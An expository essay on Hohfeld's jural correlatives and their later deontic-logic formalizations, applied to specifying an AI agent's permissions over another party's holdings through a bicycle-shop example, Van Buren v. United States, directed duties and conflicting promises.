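# Hohfeld's jural correlatives as a formal vocabulary for AI permissions

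## Hohfeld's eight terms and the question about AI

Hohfeld's jural correlatives are four pairs of terms for legal relations between two parties ("jural" roughly means "legal"). Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American law professor, set them out in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). Each pair describes one relation from both parties' positions. If one party has a claim, the other has a duty, and if one has a power, the other has a liability. Legal theorists use the scheme to distinguish the several different things lawyers mean by "right". Logicians from Stig Kanger to Marek Sergot later turned part of it into a formal calculus. Because of this, the scheme might also have a more recent use, which is to specify what an AI agent (software that acts with some autonomy) may do to things that belong to somebody else.

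"Permitted" is a poor word for describing what an AI agent may do, because it has several meanings. If someone says that an agent "is permitted to" sell a bicycle, they could mean that nobody may complain if it does, or that anyone who blocks the sale does wrong. They could also mean that the sale will be legally effective, so the buyer will own the bicycle, or that nobody can withdraw the permission.

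Hohfeld gave ordinary examples in which one of these meanings applies and another does not. The owners of a shrimp salad tell X that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not agree to keep out of his way. If X manages to eat it, he has wronged none of them. If one owner grips the dish so tightly that X gets nothing, that owner has not wronged X either. So "nobody may complain" can be true while "others must let him" is false. A landowner who has promised Y never to sell to Z still has the legal capacity to sell to Z, but is not free, as against Y, to use it. The sale would be effective, but Y could complain. Permissions also differ in whether they can be withdrawn. A seller can normally revoke an offer before the buyer accepts, but a seller who has taken money for an option has no power to revoke it during the agreed period. Someone who writes "permitted" into an AI agent's instructions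 may have chosen one of the four meanings, but more likely has not noticed that there is a choice.

### What Hohfeld wanted to cure

Hohfeld was born in Oakland, California, in 1879, studied at Berkeley and Harvard Law School, and taught at Stanford from 1905. Yale offered him a post because of the 1913 article. He used his own terminology to negotiate the move. After one year, he would have the "right" to a permanent appointment at Yale and the "privilege" of returning to Stanford. Many of his Yale students feared he would fail them and petitioned the university's president to send him back. He stayed, and died in October 1918, at 39, during the influenza pandemic. Hohfeld had meant the article mainly for law students, but Ted Sichelman, who annotated it in *Wesley Hohfeld's Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, concedes that both students and professors have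 found it hard to parse.

Hohfeld objected that lawyers assumed they could reduce every legal relation to "rights" and "duties", and so used "right" for any advantage a person had. He thought this damaged reasoning, and warned that "chameleon-hued words are a peril both to clear thought and to lucid expression." One of his examples is Lord Lindley's opinion in *Quinn v. Leathem*. Lindley starts from a trader's liberty to deal with anyone willing to deal with him. He then calls that liberty a right and, because rights come with duties, concludes that everybody else has a general duty not to prevent the trader from exercising it. The liberty does not imply such a duty. Perhaps the law ought to impose one, but Hohfeld held that this is a question of justice and policy, which a judge should argue on its merits rather than settle by calling the liberty a right.

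Hohfeld also criticized the habit of confusing legal relations with the physical and mental facts that give rise to them. A man who says he has "transferred" his watch may mean that he handed it over, or that he passed on his legal interest while keeping the watch in his pocket. "Power" can mean the physical capacity to do something or the legal capacity to bring about a legal result. An AI agent with a password can do many things, but having the password doesn't settle any of the legal questions about them. People also use "property" for both the land and the owner's legal interest in it, often within one sentence. The neutral word *holding* avoids this ambiguity. It means whatever a party has a legal position over, whether a thing, an account, a file or a contract.

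*Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, a 1917 sequel with nearly the same title, dealt with ownership. Lawyers had long distinguished rights *in personam*, such as a creditor's right against one debtor, from rights *in rem*, which hold against the world at large and which people often picture as rights over a thing. Hohfeld denied that anyone has a right against a thing. In his analysis, a landowner has a separate claim against each other person that they stay off the land. He called claims of this kind "multital" and claims like the creditor's "paucital".

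Sreenivasan (2024), in *Rights in Rem and the Multital Ménagerie*, brings out the merits of this picture. If the owner lets two friends onto the land, his claims against those two lapse and the rest stand. If one stranger trespasses, it doesn't follow that any other stranger has. Critics still find the analysis odd. Sreenivasan himself accepts the substance of the property theorist James Penner's objection that its informational burden is too great, so he amends the analysis before defending it. Newman (2017), in *Hohfeld and the Theory of in Rem Rights*, objects that Hohfeld failed to see how useful the old distinction is, both for thinking about property and for guiding conduct.

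### The eight terms

Hohfeld wrote "right" and "no-right" where the table has "claim" and "no-claim". He suggested "claim" as the best synonym for "right" in the strict sense. Many later authors use "liberty" instead of his "privilege".

| X's position toward Y | What it means | Correlative (Y's position toward X) | Opposite (X's position if the first is absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Y owes X a duty to do or not do something | Duty | No-claim |
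| Duty | X must do or refrain from something, and owes this to Y | Claim | Privilege |
| Privilege | X owes Y no duty to refrain from an act | No-claim | Duty |
| No-claim | X has no claim that Y refrain from an act | Privilege | Claim |
| Power | X can change a legal position of Y by a voluntary act | Liability | Disability |
| Liability | Y can change a legal position of X | Power | Immunity |
| Immunity | Y cannot change a given legal position of X | Disability | Liability |
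| Disability | X cannot change a given legal position of Y | Immunity | Power |

X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, and Y has a duty to X to stay off. X also has a privilege to walk on the land, and Y has a no-claim, which means that Y has no claim that X stay off it.

An offer creates a power and a liability. Suppose A writes to B offering land worth fifteen thousand dollars for ten thousand. B now has the power to bind them both to a contract by posting an acceptance, and A has the corresponding liability until A revokes the offer. Hohfeld valued B's position at about five thousand dollars, even before B accepts. "Liability" here means being open to a change in one's legal positions, not being responsible for damage, and the change can be welcome. A citizen who is "liable" for jury service has no duty to sit on a jury until the court takes the steps that create that duty.

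Immunity and disability are so common that people rarely notice them. A stranger cannot sell X's land, so X has an immunity and the stranger has a disability. But a sheriff with a court order to sell the land to pay X's debts has a power, and X has a liability.

The two ways of pairing the terms are easy to mix up. A correlative is the same relation seen from the other party. An opposite is what the same party has when the relation is absent. In the first four rows one relation is enough to generate everything, with two operations. Start with "X has a claim that Y stay off the land". Swap the parties, and the same fact reads "Y owes X a duty to stay off". Go back to the start and deny the claim instead, and X has a no-claim. Deny it and swap the parties as well, and Y has a privilege of entering. (A privilege to enter cancels a duty to stay off, not a duty to enter, a point that Hohfeld made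 and a bare table of opposites does not display.)

The first four rows (claim, duty, privilege and no-claim) concern conduct, so they are first-order positions. The last four (power, liability, immunity and disability) work in the same way but concern changes to legal positions, so they are second-order.

Schlag (2015), in *How to Do Things with Hohfeld*, adds a rule that is very useful in practice, which is that no term on the list is the same as any other. A person may hold several positions at once, but we can't infer one from another merely because both are called "rights". Lindley made this mistake in *Quinn v. Leathem* when he inferred a claim from a privilege.

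*Hohfeld's Legal Relations* (Alspaugh 2019), a short online summary by a computer scientist, contains the same slip. It defines a right as a person's right to do an action, which exists when every other person has a duty to allow it. Hohfeld's claim is narrower because it always concerns what the *other* party must do and holds against one party at a time. If one neighbour lacks the duty, X has no right under Alspaugh's definition, but under Hohfeld's X lacks only the claim against that neighbour and keeps the rest. A program built on Alspaugh's definition would therefore give different answers from one built on Hohfeld's.

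### Ada, Ben and four acts

Ada's shop repairs and sells bicycles, and Ada runs an AI agent that does part of the shop's work. Ben is a rival dealer. He has left ten bicycles with Ada for repair, and he has a website with a public price page and, behind a login, a record of his stock. The bicycles, the website and the stock record are all holdings of Ben's. The AI agent could do four things that affect him:

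1. It could read the price page. Does anyone owe Ben a duty not to read what he has put on public view?
2. It could alter the stock record. Does Ben have a claim that others leave the record alone, and who, if anyone, could release them from the matching duty?
3. It could sell Ben's ten bicycles to a customer. Would the customer become their owner, which is a separate matter from whether the sale wrongs Ben?
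4. It could undercut Ben's prices until he closes. Is the loss of a business something that a competitor owes him a duty not to cause?

Hohfeld's terms help to state these questions but do not answer them. His colleague Arthur Corbin, an early enthusiast, warned, in a passage that Schlag quotes, that analysis alone does not tell anyone "what the law is in a single case". Whether Ben has a given claim depends on statutes, precedents, contracts and what he and Ada said when he dropped off the bicycles.

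It is also unclear whether the positions belong to the AI agent or to Ada. This question hardly came up when Hohfeld wrote. His list of the facts that create a contract between A and B begins with the fact that each of them is a human being.

### The claim and its four premises

An ambitious reader of Hohfeld could claim that his vocabulary can state exactly what an AI agent may do to another party's holdings and what it may change about them. The reader could add that an agent that keeps to such a statement is safe to have near those holdings. Together these claims need four premises, and each could be false even if the other three were true.

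In Hohfeld's scheme, every permission question concerns a relation between two parties about a described act. In Sreenivasan's formulation, X has a claim against Y that Y do something if and only if Y owes X a duty to do it, and all four of Hohfeld's relations hold between exactly two people. On this premise, the question "may the AI agent alter the record?" is incomplete until someone specifies against whom the permission holds and what counts as altering.

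Hohfeld called his eight terms "the lowest common denominators of the law" and believed they covered all legal relations, according to Balganesh, Sichelman and Smith in *Hohfeld at the Crossroads*, the introduction to a centenary volume on his work. Schlag notes that Hohfeld did not argue for the taxonomy, but presented it and used it to expose other people's confusions. That use is good evidence that the distinctions are real, but rather weak evidence that none are missing. Hohfeld also died before working out how single relations combine into larger wholes such as ownership, and Balganesh and colleagues leave open whether such a whole is just the sum of its parts.

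Hohfeld declined to define his eight terms. He thought each basic relation was of its own kind, which made formal definitions "always unsatisfactory, if not altogether useless", so he taught the terms through examples. Law students can learn from examples, but a program needs formal definitions to decide whether one permission follows from another, and later logicians had to supply them.

Anyone who proposes to govern an AI agent with Hohfeld's vocabulary needs an agent that respects the positions to leave others' holdings safe. Ben should be able to leave his bicycles in Ada's shop, and keep his own shop open across the street, without having to trust the software's good intentions. Hohfeld did not promise this, and a lawyer would have no reason to want it from him. Other people can have duties to leave Ben's bicycles and stock record alone, but his customers are free to go elsewhere.

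## Claims, duties and privileges over conduct

One of Hohfeld's terms, duty, is enough to define the other three positions over conduct. Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, a survey of the logic that grew out of Hohfeld's scheme, writes the definitions in a notation adapted from the legal philosopher Lars Lindahl:

- Right(x, y, F) ↔ Duty(y, x, F)
- Privilege(x, y, F) ↔ ¬Duty(x, y, not-F)
- No-right(x, y, F) ↔ ¬Right(x, y, F)

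Here x and y are parties and F is an act. The double arrow means "if and only if", ¬ means "it is not the case that", and not-F means refraining from F. "Right" and "No-right" are the claim and the no-claim. The party named first holds the position, but the act always belongs to whoever has the duty or the privilege. So Right(Ben, AI, F) concerns something that the AI agent does, and Ben himself need not do anything. (For now "AI" can stand for the agent or for Ada, since the formulas are the same whichever of them holds the position.)

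Sergot calls the notation semi-formal, partly because it leaves refraining unexplained. A sleeping person does not read Ben's price page, but it would be odd to say they refrain from reading it.

### The missing negation

A person has a privilege to do something when he has no duty not to do it, so the definition contains two negations. A piece in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates them with a workman and a landowner. If the workman has no duty *not* to go on the land, he has a liberty, or privilege, to go on it, and if he has a duty to go on it, he has no liberty to stay off. In a similar example from Hohfeld, a landowner contracts with Y to enter his own land. The owner then has both a duty to Y to enter and a privilege, toward Y, of entering. If a privilege to enter were the absence of a duty to enter, the contract would have ended that privilege.

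Hohfeld's table has no place for the inner negation, which causes trouble when we look for the correlative of a privilege. Suppose the AI agent has a privilege toward Ben to read his price page.

1. By definition, the AI owes Ben no duty not to read: ¬Duty(AI, Ben, not-read).
2. A duty that the AI owes Ben is the same thing as a claim that Ben has against the AI. So Ben has no claim that it not read: ¬Right(Ben, AI, not-read).
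3. The absence of a claim is a no-claim: No-right(Ben, AI, not-read).

The correlative of a privilege to read is therefore a no-claim that the holder *not* read. A privilege and its no-claim have contrary contents, unlike a claim and its duty, which have the same content. The opposites are irregular in the same way, since a claim and a no-claim have the same content but a duty and a privilege do not. Sergot reports that Stig and Helle Kanger pointed out these discrepancies in 1966, as did Lindahl in 1977. In *Rights as formal combinations of normative variables*, Duarte makes the same correction, calling the correlative of a liberty a "no-right not". He would also replace "opposite" with "contradictory", because if one of the two positions holds, the other does not.

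Hohfeld's table pairs privilege with no-right but omits a negation that his text includes. He wrote that the correlative of X's privilege of entering is Y's no-right "that X shall not enter". Duarte doesn't think the mistake is especially problematic, and for human readers he is probably right. But a program that copied the table literally would contain the rule that the AI has a privilege to do F whenever Ben has no claim that it do F. Ben has no claim that the AI alter his stock record, because nobody has promised him any alterations, so the program would permit the AI to alter the record and to do anything else that nobody had ordered.

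### Privilege without protection

Even with the negation restored, the correlative of a privilege specifies only which claim Ben lacks and puts no duty on him. In the notation, Lord Lindley's mistake in *Quinn v. Leathem* (1901) was to infer Duty(z, trader, not-prevent) from Privilege(trader, z, deal). Only No-right(z, trader, not-deal) follows from the definitions. Dealing is the trader's act and preventing is z's, so swapping parties or adding negations cannot turn a statement about one into a statement about the other. Lindley made an exception for people whose own liberty of action justified the interference, but that exception still presupposes the duty.

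Hohfeld's shrimp salad example, in which X has a privilege without a claim, has a second version in which X has a claim without a privilege. X owns the salad and promises Y that he will never eat it. As against Y, X loses his privilege of eating the salad but keeps his claim that Y not eat it. X still has that privilege as against A, who had no part in the promise.

People who use "right" for both positions may also see conflicts that do not exist. In *Mogul Steamship Co. v. McGregor*, Lord Bowen saw an apparent conflict between one trader's right to protection in his trade and a rival's right to run his business as he pleased. Hohfeld replied that the first is a claim and the second a privilege, so they cannot conflict. To the extent that the rival has a privilege to act, the first trader has no claim that he refrain. A court still has to decide how far each extends, but without weighing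 one right against another.

This answers the question about act 1, provided that no other rule gives Ben a claim against people who read his price page. The AI agent may read the page, and Ben may block it, for example by taking the page down, putting it behind a login or refusing requests from Ada's shop. Privilege(AI, Ben, read) and Privilege(Ben, AI, block) are consistent, and neither party wrongs the other by acting first. Ben may not crash Ada's server to keep her agent away, because Ada has a claim that he not do so, which she would have even if her agent had never looked at his prices.

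Protecting the agent's reading requires a separate rule against blocking it. Sergot adds such a rule in an example adapted from Lindahl, where one neighbour has a "right" to put up a boundary fence. He expresses this right by permitting that neighbour to see to it that there is a fence and forbidding the other to see to it that there is none. He admits that this is only an approximation. It doesn't cover failed attempts to interfere, or settle what the second neighbour owes if he does interfere.

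Duarte disagrees with Hohfeld here and thinks a complete permission must include some protection, namely a duty on others not to take away the holder's ability to act. In his example, which uses characters from *The Magic Flute*, everyone is allowed to sing, but Monostatos knocks Pamina unconscious. A permission applies only to someone who is able to act, so Monostatos has in effect changed the rule to "everyone except Pamina may sing", although he has no legal power to change it.

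This argument assumes that being unable to use a permission means losing it, which Hohfeld could deny. When A grips the dish, X can't eat the salad, but he would still wrong nobody by eating it, and his privilege never amounted to more than that. Duarte's duty would also give the AI agent little protection, because the ability he has in mind is the holder's own mental and physical capacity, not the state of the world around the holder. So Ben would seem to have a duty not to disable the agent, but could still take down the page.

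### One-way and two-way privileges

Privilege(x, y, F) leaves open whether x may also refrain from F. A workman who has agreed to go on someone's land has a one-way privilege, because he may enter but may not stay away. A two-way privilege combines Privilege(x, y, F) with Privilege(x, y, not-F), so x has no duty to y either to do F or to refrain from it. Logicians call an act "facultative" when it is permitted but not obligatory.

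Rule-writers easily leave it unclear whether permission to do something includes permission not to do it. Sergot discusses a rule language by Ronald Lee, who illustrated it with a university car park where each action could be permitted, obligatory or prohibited. An obligatory action is presumably also permitted, so the categories overlap unless "permitted" means facultative, or optional. Duarte argues that permissions in legislation are normally two-way. If an authority announces that everyone may sing, people understand that they may also keep quiet. This seems right for public announcements, but instructions for an AI agent often concern work that somebody expects it to do.

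Suppose Ada tells her agent to check Ben's prices every morning. The agent has a two-way privilege toward Ben, who has no grounds for complaint whether it reads his price page or not. It also owes Ada a duty to read the page, so it has at most a one-way privilege toward her, to read it. If its rules contained only the entry "reading the price page: permitted", the agent could skip the job without breaking them.

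The three definitions don't imply that a person with a duty to do something also has a privilege to do it, because they allow x to owe y both F and not-F. Standard deontic logic, the usual modal logic of obligation, excludes such conflicts by axiom. The axiom is harder to accept when the duties are owed to different people. If Ada orders her agent to alter Ben's stock record and Ben has a claim that it leave the record alone, the agent may have both duties, and it will then breach one of them.

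### When no rule mentions the act

Suppose neither the law nor Ben's website has any rule about software that reads prices. The AI agent then has a *weak* permission to read the page, because no rule forbids it. If Ben states on the site that anyone may read the page, with or without software, the agent has a *strong* permission, because a rule allows it. Both count as privileges, since the agent has no duty to refrain in either case. Sergot's formal language doesn't distinguish them either, because he defines "it is permitted that A" as "it is not obligatory that not-A", which is true in both cases.

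Hohfeld argued that a privilege is more than a gap in the law. The English jurist Sir Frederick Pollock had held that freedom to act takes on the character of a legal right only when we consider the risk of interference. Hohfeld answered that a permissive rule is as real as a prohibition. His answer is convincing where the permissive rule removes a duty. One of his examples is an ordinance allowing a town constable to kill uncollared dogs, which cancels a duty the constable would otherwise owe to their owners. Another is an assault, which gives the victim a privilege to use force in self-defence. Hohfeld's answer is less convincing for weak permissions, where there is no permissive rule.

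The difference matters when someone adds a prohibition. If Ben announces that software may not read his prices, and the announcement is legally effective, a weak permission ends. But a strong permission contradicts a prohibition, as Duarte notes, so if the old notice is still on the site, somebody has to decide which prevails.

An AI agent also needs a default for cases where it finds no rule. It could treat an act as allowed unless forbidden, or as forbidden unless allowed. Both defaults appear in the cases Hohfeld quotes. Baron Alderson held that a trader may normally carry on his business as he chooses "in all matters not contrary to law". The default is reversed for land. The court in *Clifford v. O'Neill* defined a licence as permission for an act that would otherwise be a trespass, so a visitor needs permission, not just the absence of a prohibition.

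A privilege is the absence of a duty, and failing to find a duty doesn't show that there is none, so the definition doesn't determine which default to use. If Ada's agent has an incomplete list of Ben's claims, it will often find no duty where it has one. Each omission could then cause Ben a loss under the permissive default, whereas it would inconvenience Ada under the strict one. This is a good reason to prefer the strict default for acts that change other people's holdings, such as altering the stock record. The strict default shouldn't apply to every act, because an agent that needed permission before reading any page could not read Ben's site to find out whether he had given permission.

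The strict default also gives Ben no claim that Ada's agent stay away from his page. If Ada tells the agent never to read a competitor's page without express permission, and it reads Ben's page anyway, it has disobeyed Ada but has not wronged Ben.

### Which act is it?

So far F has been a short name such as "read" or "alter", without a definition of which acts it covers. Some details of an act can decide a case, while others make no legal difference. Hohfeld remarked that if A sues because B's dog bit him, it doesn't matter whether the dog was Jim or Dick.

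In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether purpose was such a detail. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a law enforcement database for a licence plate after a man offered him about $5,000. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers people who use authorized access to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter", and he was sentenced to 18 months in prison.

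Everyone agreed that Van Buren could retrieve licence-plate records with his login and had broken department policy. They disputed whether the relevant act was "retrieving a record" or "retrieving a record for private gain". Six justices chose the first description and reversed the conviction. Justice Barrett explained their reading with two folders. A person who may take information from Folder Y does not violate the provision by taking it for a bad purpose, but violates it by taking information from Folder X, which is closed to them. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. On the Government's reading, an employee could open a file lawfully in the morning to prepare for a meeting and unlawfully in the afternoon to help with a job application to a competitor.

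The majority relied mainly on the Act's wording and on Congress's removal of a reference to "purposes" from the 1984 version. It also worried about how much criminal liability would depend on the drafting of policies. One police department might ban *using the database* for private purposes, and another *using information from the database* for private purposes. Van Buren's search could break either rule, but on the Government's reading only a breach of the first would be a crime.

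Justice Thomas, writing for the three dissenters, thought that permission to use someone else's property always depends on the circumstances. A valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. A neighbour with permission to draw water from a spring for himself trespasses if he comes to draw it for somebody else. Thomas also objected that, under the majority's test, an employee who deletes every file just before resigning would escape liability if he could properly have altered each file in some situation, while someone who plays solitaire would be a criminal if the employer had closed the games folder completely.

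A duty not to retrieve records at all includes a duty not to retrieve them for money, but the reverse is not true. Hohfeld defines a privilege as the absence of a duty to refrain, so a privilege to retrieve records in general means only that *some* way of retrieving them is open. Van Buren could therefore, without contradiction, have a privilege toward his department under the general description and a duty to refrain under the specific one. The justices disagreed about which description the statute uses. Thomas accused the majority of excusing anyone who was entitled to the information in at least one circumstance. The majority rejected that description of its position, although the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a summary for Congress, describes the holding in much the same way.

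Duarte reads general permissions more broadly. He holds that a permission to sing covers, at least at first sight, every way of singing, though a rule against damaging someone's reputation also applies to a song that does so. So "the AI may alter the record" could mean that some way of altering it is permissible, or that every way is permissible unless another rule forbids it. Someone who writes that sentence into an agent's instructions probably means the second, but the definition of a privilege covers only the first.

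In Act 2, the agent alters Ben's stock record. If Ada's shop has no login, the agent isn't authorized to access the record, whatever its reasons for altering it. Suppose instead that Ben has given the shop a login so that it can mark his bicycles as repaired, and the agent marks a bicycle that nobody has touched. Ben allowed this act if it is described as "changing the repair status", but not if it is described as "falsifying the repair status". On the majority's reading in *Van Buren*, the false entry would probably not exceed authorized access, since the agent may change that field on other occasions. But this doesn't show that the agent has a privilege toward Ben to make false entries. Ben may well have a claim under the terms on which he gave Ada the login, just as Van Buren had broken his department's policy whether or not he had exceeded authorized access.

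The case would be harder if the login also gave access to Ben's stock quantities but his terms prohibited the shop from accessing them. The US Supreme Court expressly left open whether the "gates" are only technical barriers or can also be limits in contracts and policies. That question matters in disputes between online platforms and AI agents.

Ada could avoid some of these problems by describing the act more narrowly. She could write "may set a bicycle's status to 'repaired' after the mechanic has finished with it" instead of "may alter the stock record". Ben can check that condition by looking at the bicycle. A purpose would be much harder to check, because a log that records only the login, the time and the new entry looks the same whether the agent meant to inform him or to mislead him. Narrow wording also makes clear what Ada would be asking for if she wanted more freedom, though Ben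 can release her only from duties that are his to waive.

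## To whom a duty is owed and who can permit the act

The word "obligatory" does not specify who can lift an obligation. Suppose Ada writes into her agent's rules that it is obligatory not to alter Ben's stock record, and a month later she tells the agent to alter it. If Ada made the rule only to save herself trouble, she can lift it. But if the agent owes Ben a duty to leave the record alone, Ada's instruction does not remove that duty, because only Ben or someone acting for him can release the agent from it.

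Philosophers call a duty that one party owes to another, the counterparty, a *directed duty*. Jonker's *In Defense of Directed Duties* gives the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. Someone who breaks the promise does wrong and also wrongs Stephanie. The operator O of standard deontic logic, "it is obligatory that", can express that breaking the promise is wrong, but not that it wrongs Stephanie. According to Markovich's *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights* (2019), the logicians Herrestad and Krogh called this "a loss of direction". They solved it by giving the operator two indices, one for the party with the duty and one for the counterparty. The notation Duty(x, y, F) also specifies both parties.

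Markovich points out that privileges have a direction, as duties do, although formal work usually gives a direction only to duties. A privilege can be held toward a particular person even though it is only the absence of a duty. In Hohfeld's salad example, the owner who promised Y not to eat the salad lacked the privilege of eating it toward Y, but kept it toward everyone else.

### Claimants and beneficiaries

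There are two main accounts of what makes someone the counterparty. On the claimant account, it is the person who can enforce or waive the duty. On the beneficiary account, it is the person the duty benefits. On either account, Ben is the counterparty of the duty to leave his stock record alone.

The person to whom a duty is owed may not be the person who benefits from it. Suppose Ben pays Ada to deliver a bicycle to his niece Eva as a present. Ben made the contract, so he would normally be the one who can sue if the bicycle never arrives and the one who can call off the delivery, even though Eva gets the bicycle. If an AI agent handling the delivery treats Eva as the counterparty and she tells it not to bother, it will leave the bicycle in the shop, when Ben might have wanted the bicycle to go to his other niece.

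Sergot holds that the two accounts describe different notions that often coincide. Markovich finds the distinction artificial and observes that it has made no difference to the formulas. She is right about the formulas, because both accounts put a name in the same place. But the name can differ between the accounts, and an agent that uses the formula to decide whose permission to accept needs the right one.

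The beneficiary account also needs a limit, because a breach can hurt many people. If the agent garbles Ben's stock record, his staff and his bank may suffer too. *Rights, Harming and Wronging* (Kurki 2018) restates the interest theory of rights, a version of the beneficiary account, using a test that Matthew Kramer devised to limit who holds a right. Under this test, a party holds the right only if a breach would bring about something *typically* detrimental to that party. Suppose the agent corrects an error in Ben's record without asking. Ben is better off, but unrequested changes to a person's records are typically bad for that person, so he can still have a claim against them. An agent that considered only whether this particular change would hurt Ben would miss the claim. The test may not exclude the bank, because it also tends to lose something when a borrower's records go wrong.

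The claimant account has trouble with people who cannot act for themselves. Markovich notes that many legal systems distinguish the capacity to have rights from the capacity to change them (in German, *Rechtsfähigkeit* and *Handlungsfähigkeit*), and that children have the first but lack some or all of the second. If a nine-year-old leaves her bicycle for repair and tells the agent it can sell the bicycle, the agent shouldn't treat this as a release, even though the claim is hers. A specification should therefore have separate entries for the holder of a claim and the person who can release the duty, even if the same name usually goes in both.

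Enforcement may need an entry as well. Stone (2021) describes a common assumption that the holder of a private right may demand that nobody else enforce it without authorization. She asks why suitably placed third parties, including the state, should not be allowed to do so. On the common assumption, if Ada's agent caught a stranger altering Ben's record, it could tell Ben but would need his authorization to pursue the stranger on his behalf.

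### Defining a duty by the power to sue

In 1986 the logician David Makinson suggested a definition that fits the claimant account. On his informal version, x bears an obligation to y that F if and only if y has the power to sue x if F is not fulfilled. For a moral code, he replaces the power to sue with being "entitled to complain". So the agent owes Ben a duty to leave the record alone if Ben can sue when it doesn't.

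Sergot objects that people can also sue without grounds. A crank who has never met Ben could sue Ada because her agent altered Ben's record. The crank would lose, but he has the power to start proceedings, so on Makinson's definition the agent owed him a duty as well. Sergot thinks the definition needs to include some expectation of success. It can't require a guarantee, since litigation is never certain, and he finds it "very far from clear" how to define a weaker expectation.

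Markovich discusses a second problem, which Makinson himself had noticed. In elementary logic, "if F is not true, then y can sue" is true whenever F is true. If the agent happens to send Ben a birthday card, then "if it does not send the card, Ben can sue" is true, and the definition implies that the agent owed Ben a card.

Her own definition puts "necessarily" in front of the conditional and replaces the power to sue with a claim against the courts. In her version, x owes y a duty to see to it that F if and only if, necessarily, if x doesn't see to it that F, then y has a claim against the judiciary that it make x compensate for this. Compensating can include doing late what x should have done on time. The crank has no claim to compensation, so the agent owes him nothing. A child can have such a claim even if someone else must bring the case, and so can a victim when a public authority starts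 the case.

The drawback of the definition is that it explains one claim by another. If the court also fails in its duty, y would need a further claim against somebody else, and so on. Markovich stops the regress either by barring the judiciary from the place of x or by ending the series at the highest court of appeal. Explaining claims by other claims is reasonable in a description of how they behave in a legal system, which is what she wants, since Hohfeld thought that claims could not be reduced to anything else. But the definition won't help Ada's agent find out whether Ben has a claim, because the agent would first have to know what a court ought to award him.

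### Lindahl's "wronged by"

Lars Lindahl proposed a different definition in 1994, which Sergot considers simple but very promising. It uses W(y, x) for "y is wronged by x":

- Duty(x, y, F) =def □(¬F → W(y, x))

The box □ means "necessarily", and F is now a statement rather than the name of an act. x owes y that F when, necessarily, x wrongs y if F is false. If F is "the AI leaves the record alone", the AI owes this to Ben when any failure to do so would wrong him. The crank is not a counterexample to this definition, because he can sue without having been wronged.

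Lindahl does not define "wronged", so his formula cannot settle who is wronged by what. The formula also depends on the assumption that claims and wrongs go together. Jonker (2017), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, discusses counterexamples to this assumption by the philosophers Cornell and Frick. Jonker defends the assumption by arguing that a claim can be more or less abstract, for example indefinite rather than definite. A customer who has paid a shop for "a red bicycle" has an indefinite claim, which any of several bicycles would satisfy, while a customer who has paid for the one in the window has a definite claim to that bicycle.

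Permission causes a difficulty that is easier to repair. If Ben agrees to an alteration, it doesn't wrong him, so it is possible for the AI to alter the record without wronging Ben. If "necessarily" covers all possible circumstances, the formula implies that the AI never had a duty to leave the record alone, merely because Ben *could* have agreed. The easiest repair is to write the permission into F, as in "the AI leaves the record alone unless Ben has agreed otherwise". But then an AI that alters the record with Ben's agreement fulfills its duty, whereas for Hohfeld the agreement ends the duty and creates a privilege. To represent that, the logic would have to treat Ben's agreement as the exercise of a power to change legal relations.

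With some further assumptions, Sergot derives that if x owes y a duty to see to it that F, then y owes x a duty not to see to it that F is false. The key assumption is that someone who causes another party to wrong him has himself wronged that party. Suppose the agent has to deliver a bicycle to a customer by noon, and the customer locks the gate to keep it out. She can hardly complain about the missed delivery, and she has wronged the agent, or Ada, by causing it. A duty therefore gives the party who owes it some protection against the party it is owed to, unlike a bare privilege such as the agent's privilege of reading Ben's prices.

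### One bicycle and two buyers

In Sergot's presentation, Lindahl's definition and two more assumptions together have a less welcome consequence, which is that no two directed duties can conflict. Both assumptions use a constant S, meaning "something bad has occurred", which comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson's method of defining obligation. The first is that S is true whenever anyone is wronged. The second is that S is not necessary, so it is always possible for nothing bad to occur.

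Suppose Ada has authorized her agent to make binding promises, and it promises the same bicycle to two buyers, Cleo and Dan, each for noon on Saturday. Let C be "Cleo has the bicycle at noon on Saturday" and D be "Dan has the bicycle at noon on Saturday".

1. The duty to Cleo is □(¬C → W(Cleo, AI)).
2. The duty to Dan is □(¬D → W(Dan, AI)).
3. They can't both have the bicycle, so □(C → ¬D).
4. From 2 and 3, if Cleo has it then Dan is wronged: □(C → W(Dan, AI)).
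5. C is either true or false, so from 1 and 4, one of them is wronged whatever happens: □(W(Cleo, AI) ∨ W(Dan, AI)).
6. Anybody's being wronged makes S true, so □S.
7. But S is not necessary, so 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

Step 7 implies that either Cleo or Dan never had a claim. This is wrong, because both relied on a promise, and whoever goes without the bicycle has a valid complaint. The theorem also applies to duties of different people, so Ada could not owe Ben that a bicycle be in her shop on Saturday while a courier owes Cleo that it be somewhere else.

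Step 5, by contrast, is the right result, because the agent has got itself into a position where it will wrong somebody. This step follows from Lindahl's definition alone, and the problem comes from the assumptions about S. We could drop the assumption that S is avoidable, but Anderson's method counts F as obligatory when, necessarily, S is true if F is false. If S were true whatever happened, everything would be obligatory, including both altering Ben's record and leaving it alone.

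It is better to drop the link between W and S and assume only that each party can avoid wronging any one other party, though perhaps not all of them at once. The agent could have kept its promise to Cleo or its promise to Dan, but not both. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) achieves a similar effect by using a separate obligation operator for each ordered pair of parties. Each operator obeys standard deontic logic, so the agent can't owe Cleo both C and not-C, but the logic has no rule connecting the duty to Cleo with the duty to Dan. The two duties can therefore conflict without making the whole set of rules inconsistent.

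This matters for software because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A program that used the no-conflict theorem and also recorded both sales could derive that it may sell Ben's ten bicycles. A programmer could avoid this by having the program delete the promise to one buyer, but then the agent would have no reason to apologize to that buyer or offer a refund.

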